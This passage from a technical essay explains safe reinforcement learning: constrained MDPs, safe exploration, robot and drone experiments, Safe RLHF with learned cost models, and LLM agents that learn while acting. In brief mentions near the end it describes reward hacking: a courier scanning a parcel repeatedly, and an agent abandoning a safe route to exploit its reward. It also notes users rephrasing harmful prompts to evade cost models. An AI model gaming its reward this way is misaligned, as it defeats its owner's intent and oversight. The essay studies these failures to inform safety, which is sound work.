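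The confidence also falls with each update, because the failure probabilities add up. With a failure probability of 0.0001 per update, the confidence is 60% after the roughly 4,000 updates in the drone's training. With 0.00001, it is 96%. At that smaller probability, with e = 0.1 and no component of the estimated g above 1, the theorem requires about 490 million episodes per update. The drone's training used 8,192 parallel simulations, each covering about a quarter of a second of flight.

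If the first policy is unsafe, the guaranteed excess is multiplied by 1 − ah at each update, apart from the error terms. For the drone, it halves every 46 updates. For the humanoid, 94% of it could remain after the roughly 6,000 updates it took to learn to squat.

The policies have no ε-optimality guarantee. They come close to a point where no small change would raise the reward without breaking the constraint, but a very different policy might still get a much higher reward.

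### What the experiments tested

All these methods did well in experiments, but none of the robots ran the algorithm that the theorem describes.

| Experiment | Learning took place | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and cart-pole | in simulation | 5 per task |
| Race car, Sampling-Based Safe RL | on the real car | 3 |
| Race car, SOOPER | on the real car | 5 |
| Humanoid and drone | in simulation | 5 per task |

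δ is the chance that a whole training run goes wrong, so the number of runs matters. At 95% confidence, five runs without a violation rule out only failure probabilities above 45%, and three runs only those above 63%.

In the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the learner had to swing a pole upright while limiting either the pole's speed or how far the cart moved from the centre. Vignola and colleagues' method had no violations. A version that tested policies only on the best guess exceeded the threshold in both tasks. This is good evidence that checking several functions helps.

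The program used Gaussian processes, as in the theorem, but only 30 functions. It also drew a new random error at every step instead of following fixed functions, replaced the constraints with fixed penalties, and kept the required uncertainty at a hand-chosen level. In a comparison, two sampling schemes closer to the theory earned similar rewards. One of them, which redrew its functions before every episode, exceeded the cart-pole threshold of 1.5 by about 0.006 on average in its worst episodes. The comparison estimated expected cost by averaging over five test episodes. If a policy had an accident in one episode out of ten, five test episodes would include no accident 59% of the time.

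The race car was a small remote-controlled vehicle that had to reach a target behind tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the threshold of 15 allowed light contact. Vignola and colleagues first used a safe but mediocre policy to collect 25,000 transitions, or about seven minutes of driving. The car then learned for 75 episodes. It got more reward than the initial policy and kept its cost below the threshold, while a version that averaged its cost predictions had higher costs during training.

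The car experiment used five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. None of the five is guaranteed to be close to the truth, and the paper states that the theorems don't apply. The starting data only approximately met the assumption of a safe baseline. The reported cost is an average over three runs, so a single run could have exceeded 15 while the average stayed below it.

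They also ran this version on simulated benchmarks, 25 times per task from five starting models, and report that it stayed safe throughout. These runs are more informative than the three on the car, though runs that share a starting model aren't independent.

SOOPER learned on the same kind of car, starting from a policy trained in a simulator. Wendl and colleagues report that it roughly doubled the initial policy's reward over five runs and met the constraint throughout. It too used neural networks, whose disagreement may not be calibrated. It also learned the rewards and costs, which the theorem treats as known. The cost measured on the car was again an average over runs.

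Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl. For squatting, its base had to stay at least 0.4 metres above the ground, and for crawling, its base and head had to stay below 0.2 metres. The algorithm limited a smoothed, discounted count of unsafe steps, but they measured the share of ten-second episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the probability of a violation during an episode. Plain PPO had many more violations than the new method. PPO with a well-chosen penalty weight did about as well as the new method on squatting, but the right weight varied a lot between tasks.

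The drone had to hover at changing targets while some obstacles drifted and others flew towards it. Its violation rate stayed low during training, and it earned a reward comparable to PPO with hand-set safety penalties, which was less safe. In both sets of experiments, training used far fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires, did not apply its limit on step sizes and relied on estimates with unknown bias. The theorem also assumes a fixed constraint, but the height limit for crawling tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

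Mestres and colleagues trained both robots' policies entirely in a simulator, varying friction, delays and other disturbances to prepare them for the real world, and then transferred the finished policies to the hardware. The real drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena. However, the violation rates during training come from simulated flights, and the theorem's V_c(π) is the expected cost in the simulator.

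## Why a claim about deployment needs both guarantees

An owner who wants to put a courier robot to work needs both a guarantee about training and one about the returned policy if four premises are true:

1. The robot learns where its mistakes do harm.
2. The owner will use the policy that it returns.
3. That policy has to earn enough to be worth using.
4. The formal cost tracks the real harm.

Premises 1 and 4 require safe exploration, with V_c(π) ≤ d for every training policy π. Premises 2, 3 and 4 require the returned policy to meet the same limit and be ε-optimal. Without premise 4, neither guarantee limits real harm.

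The first premise is often true. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives driving in mixed traffic and healthcare advice as cases where learners must collect data in the real world, because simulators are not accurate enough or people have to take part. The paper uses the same threshold d for data collection and testing.

### Three couriers

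A courier that always takes the street is safe during and after training, but it is ε-optimal only if ε is at least 3. If the owner's robot already stayed on the street before training, then training has not improved it.

A second courier takes the shortcut on every delivery until it has enough data to return a strictly feasible policy within 0.5 of the best reward. By the earlier estimate, that takes about 26,600 trips, with an expected 5,320 collisions. A limit of 0.1 collisions per delivery would have allowed 2,660. Testing the returned policy would not reveal the collisions that occurred during learning.

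For this courier, a safe explorer has to make the same number of trips down the shortcut to learn as much, so it has the same 5,320 collisions. Safe exploration spreads them over at least 53,200 deliveries, which limits the rate of harm but not the total harm done during learning. But the owner has agreed to accept this rate from a working robot, and the robot delivers parcels the whole time.

Some published algorithms are safe in tests but do not enforce the cost limit while they collect data. Li and colleagues describe one called ORAC. It is off-policy, meaning it gathers data with one policy while improving another, so limiting the cost of the policy being improved does not limit the cost of the one gathering data. Their own algorithm, COX-Q, lets exploratory actions depart from the current policy only as far as the estimated cost allows. They acknowledge that this does not control the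 cost effectively early in training, when the estimates are poor.

The third courier takes the shortcut with 10% probability on each of its first 100 deliveries, which is safe however risky the shortcut is. It then returns the policy with the best estimated performance, without allowing a margin for error. There is a 13% chance that it has had no collisions by then, in which case it estimates the shortcut's risk as zero and returns "always the shortcut", which has twice the permitted collision rate. A guarantee about the training policies carries over to the returned policy only if that policy is one of the training policies, is a mixture of them, or has passed the same safety test.

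### When one guarantee is enough

If the robot learns in a simulator, the first premise is false and the owner doesn't need safe exploration. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, has a fixed rule that developers should train and evaluate agents that operate websites using a copy of the site, because an agent exploring the live site might repeat an irreversible action thousands of times. Only the finished agent works on the live site, where a person confirms risky actions. The owner still needs the returned policy to be feasible, and a simulator can establish that only to the extent that it matches the real environment.

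The owner can drop the reward guarantee if nobody will use the returned policy. A rover that maps a crater has done its job once the map is complete, so it needs to be safe only while it explores.

A system that keeps learning in use never returns a final policy. Every policy it runs is both a training policy and a deployed one, so it always needs safe exploration, and a limit on regret replaces ε-optimality. Its confidence bounds must also hold over an unlimited number of episodes. For example, the learner can allow a failure probability of δ/(2k²) in episode k, which adds up to less than δ over any number of episodes. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm in its bounds is then about 31 in the millionth episode, compared with 3 for a single check. The width of the bounds grows with the square root of this logarithm, so they are about three times as wide.

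### Violations in simulation, none in the real task

A learner can also explore freely in a simulator and then safely in the real world. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, study a learner that can practise on many simulated tasks before it faces a real one. The tasks are CMDPs that share states and actions but may differ in everything else. The real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, but the learner doesn't know which task it is.

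In the simulation phase, the learner may violate constraints. It does three things.

1. It draws many tasks and keeps a small set of them, such that almost every task is close to one in the set. Two tasks are close if their rewards, costs, starting probabilities and transition probabilities all differ by at most a small amount e.
2. For each task in the set, it learns a nearly optimal policy and records that policy's reward and cost.
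3. It learns one shared policy that is safe, with slack to spare, in every task in the set.

In the real task, every policy must be feasible. The learner picks the recorded policy with the highest reward as its candidate. At the start of each episode, it chooses the candidate with probability α, which starts at 0, and the shared safe policy otherwise. It compares the average reward and cost it observes with the values it recorded in simulation. If they differ by more than chance and e could produce, it discards the candidate and tries the next one. If they agree for long enough, it raises α.

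Raising α is safe because the agreement limits how far the candidate's true cost can be from its recorded cost. When e is negligible, each increase after the first multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5. If a courier's shared safe policy is to take the street and α starts at 10%, the next values are 14%, 20% and 27%. α reaches 99% after 17 increases but never reaches 100%. The candidate may slightly exceed the threshold in the real task, and the remaining share of the safe policy makes up for that.

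Let G be the number of tasks it takes to have one close to almost every other, and let ζ here be the slack of the shared policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs

G / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

samples from the real task. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest distributions of tasks. On the same scale, DOPE+, which starts without any simulated practice, needs S²A/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²). Practice therefore helps if G is well below S²A/(1 − γ).

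Whether G is that small depends on how the tasks vary. To reach this bound, e must be about (1 − γ)³εζ, which is 0.001 for γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and ζ = 1. If the tasks differ in a single number, such as friction, halving ε doubles G, so the learner needs eight times as many samples instead of four times as many. If the tasks vary widely in many ways, G becomes very large, and Ni and Kamgarpour concede that practice then offers little benefit.

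The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ log G. With G = 100, this bound is only 33% for δ = 0.01, and 93% for δ = 0.001. A smaller δ usually requires little extra data, but here it requires much more, because δ is also the share of tasks that may be unlike any in the learner's set. The algorithm starts by drawing log²(δ)/δ² simulated tasks, which is about 210,000 for δ = 0.01 and 48 million for δ = 0.001.

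The method was tested on a seven-by-seven grid, where a robot had to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differed only in how often the robot moved in a random direction. The best route was a short one between the unsafe cells when this noise was low, and a longer one along the edge when it was higher. The shared safe policy was the best policy for the noisiest task, since any policy that is safe there is also safe with less noise.

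On ten new tasks, the method and three alternatives all stayed safe, and the method's regret was about half that of the best alternative. The comparison is fair because all four started from the same safe policy. However, ten safe runs rule out only failure probabilities above 26%, at 95% confidence. The setting was also favourable, because the tasks differed in only one number and the learner could calculate the best policy for each simulated task exactly. Ni and Kamgarpour leave to future work the case where the real task comes from a different distribution, a common worry about simulators.

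### What an owner may conclude

Suppose one theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every training policy is safe, and another guarantees with the same probability that the returned policy is feasible and ε-optimal. The chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most δ + δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% for δ = 0.05.

This is true however the failures are related. If they are independent, the joint probability is at least 90.25%. If both proofs rely on the same confidence bounds, a single δ can cover both, so the joint probability is at least 95%.

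The owner of the ten-delivery courier can then say, with 90% confidence over the training process, that every policy the robot has run or will run has an expected cost of at most 1 per episode, and that the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the best safe policy's.

Over 1,000 episodes, this still allows an expected 1,000 collisions. If the robot takes the shortcut five times per episode, the actual number will be between about 945 and 1,055 in 95% of cases.

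The limit of 1,000 also leaves out failed training runs, which could produce robots with up to ten collisions per episode. If 5% of returned policies are unsafe, a fleet running these policies could average up to 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 1,450 collisions per robot. For this courier, the average is at most 1,050, because even a robot that always takes the shortcut averages only two collisions per episode.

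### What has to be true of the world

All of this assumes that the model describes the world correctly. In particular, the cost function must be right, the dynamics must not change, each episode must start afresh, and the baseline must be safe.

A guarantee can still be useful when the cost function is imperfect. If the courier's sensor detects 90% of collisions wherever they happen, a limit of 1 recorded collision per episode still limits the true number to 1.11. Errors are more serious when they depend on what the robot does. If the sensor misses every collision on a cobbled lane where the robot earns more than on the street, the lane looks free of risk, and a learner with a good reward guarantee will find it and use it as much as possible. A policy that is closer to optimal under the wrong cost may therefore exploit the error more.

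Errors in the reward cause a similar problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint while exploiting a reward that doesn't capture what its owner wants. A courier rewarded for each scan could scan the same parcel repeatedly without hitting anyone.

The dynamics can also change after training. If ice raises the shortcut's risk from 0.2 to 0.4, a robot that takes it half the time has an expected cost of 0.2, twice the limit. δ doesn't include the chance of ice. If the owner knows that the risk won't rise above 0.25, the robot can stay within the limit by taking the shortcut 40% of the time, and it earns 6.4 instead of 7.

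In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) try to prepare a policy for unfamiliar states. They use sampled runs to estimate two regions from which the policy is likely to stay safe, one by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard, and generate new training situations from the area between them. This can help with states the learner has rarely visited. But their theorem still assumes that training runs are representative of deployment runs, even though they list differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety.

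Another option is to check actions while the robot runs. Tomashevskiy tested the runtime filter described earlier in traffic that ranged from steady to rapidly changing, and the average collision rate stayed close to zero throughout. But the smallest distance to other vehicles shrank, by about a fifth in the merging task. The filter lets vehicles drive closer together when it estimates that this is safe, which leaves less room if the estimates become wrong.

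The third assumption, that each delivery starts fresh, fails if damage carries over. Suppose each unrepaired collision damages the brakes and adds 0.01 to the shortcut's risk. After ten collisions the risk is 0.3, and a policy that takes the shortcut half the time has an expected cost of 0.15. The owner can repair the robot after every collision, which restores the assumption at some expense, or include the damage in the state and treat many deliveries as one long episode. Neither helps if the robot is lost permanently, for example by driving into a canal.

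The baseline is harder to deal with, because testing it seems to require the exploration that it is supposed to make safe, but the owner often has earlier evidence. For example, if human drivers have made 299 trips by the street without a collision, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, provided that the robot drives as they did. The owner must add this conclusion's 5% chance of error to the others. With two guarantees at δ = 0.05 each, the total confidence falls from 90% to 85%.

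### Language models and a learned cost

Language models show how much depends on the cost function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned this into a CMDP. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so an episode has one step. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. A Lagrange multiplier balanced the two models' scores during the language model's training.

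The original aim was that no response should have a cost above zero, the boundary between harmless and harmful. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, the method limits the average cost instead. This weakens the guarantee more than it does for the courier, whose costs are never negative, because harmless responses have negative costs that can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. Because costs can be negative, Markov's inequality doesn't apply, so limiting the average doesn't by itself limit how often the model produces harmful responses.

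In practice, three rounds of training cut the share of responses that people judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. This is good evidence because it relies on human judgment rather than on the cost model, which was much less reliable. A version of the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly and picked the more harmful of two responses about 70% of the time.

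*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a formal guarantee with a method called HC-RLHF.

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a candidate model on the first set, with an extra margin on the cost so that it is likely to pass the test.
3. Let the candidate respond to the prompts in the test set, score the responses with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the expected cost.
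4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the threshold. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 in the costs and δ = 0.1, the average measured cost has to be about 0.2 below the threshold.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned model's expected cost is at most the threshold. It assumes that the average measured cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test set. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that prompts may change, for instance because users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

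The safety guarantee covers only the returned model, and "No Solution Found" counts as safe. An algorithm that always gave that answer would satisfy the theorem, which has no ε-optimality guarantee to rule this out.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. When n trials produce no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), a standard formula used in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026). For 30 trials, this gives 11.6%, and a one-sided bound gives 9.5%. Even if the trials were independent, they would barely be enough to confirm a failure rate below 10%, but their training data was resampled from the same pool. The learned cost model also determined what counted as unsafe, so the trials couldn't reveal its mistakes.

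### How far a cost model can be trusted

If a cost model misclassifies 14% of a language model's responses, up to 14% could be harmful even if it flags none in a test. That limit assumes the error rate stays the same after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, explains why it may not. Training changes which responses the language model produces, and a score that was accurate for the old responses can be wrong for the new ones, which a larger test set doesn't correct.

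Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the earlier cost model rated one refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". They trace another kind of error to the rankings. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so 20 responses give 20 labels and 190 comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless response's score above zero just because the other responses are even more harmless.

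They trained a classifier on "safe" and "unsafe" labels instead, and it agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. This kind of penalty works for the courier, since any weight above 30 makes "shortcut half the time" the only optimal policy. For language models, their theorem shows that the average cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε if the weight is large enough and training finds the exact optimum, but in practice they use a moderate weight. Despite the word "certifiable", the guarantee is relaxed feasibility for an average cost, and it still relies on the classifier.

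A different successor, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), deals with rare, severe harms. It compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, and can give the most harmful responses more weight. The cost model classified 97% of responses as safe under one version that focuses on the worst cases, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF. On harmful prompts from a separate benchmark, a different language model acting as judge preferred the new version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and called the rest ties. The standard deviation across three training runs was about 7 percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

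*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response, instead of retraining the model as some other successors do. This makes the trade-off easier to adjust, but the method still relies on a learned cost.

### When a language model learns while acting

None of these methods guarantees safe exploration, and so far this has mattered little. During training, the cost model scores the responses and no user has to see them, so a harmful response in the first round does little or no real damage. Even after deployment, a chat model can cause harm only through its user, whereas an agent can take harmful actions directly, as *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

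The first premise becomes true when an agent learns from its own actions in the world. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that such an agent sometimes has to try unusual or counterintuitive actions, because its earlier learning may not fit its new environment. Its owner has the least evidence about these actions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which trains agents to explore better, warns that such agents could affect their environments in unexpected ways, and recommends limited permissions, monitoring and human oversight.

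An agent that starts out safe may not stay safe as it learns. In one simulated boat race in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the language model's default route was safe, but an agent that learned from reward alone abandoned it to exploit the reward. Agents that also received a simple danger warning did much better, though they had to make mistakes to get the warnings. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, by contrast, 84% of the improvement from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. This is reassuring about average safety, but it does not guarantee that every policy during training is safe.

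Researchers have started to apply CMDPs to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes one example, SafeVLA, which again limits expected cost.

A software agent could use asking a person for approval as its safe fallback. Suppose the owner allows one irreversible mistake per 1,000 tasks. If nobody knows the agent's error rate, it can be allowed to act without approval on only 0.1% of tasks, because every such action might be a mistake. But it can also propose actions for people to review, which provides data without the harm. After 2,995 proposals without a mistake, the owner could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.001, and let the agent act without approval. This works only if the reviewers notice every mistake and the agent's policy stays fixed, because the evidence doesn't cover a policy that has changed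 through further learning.
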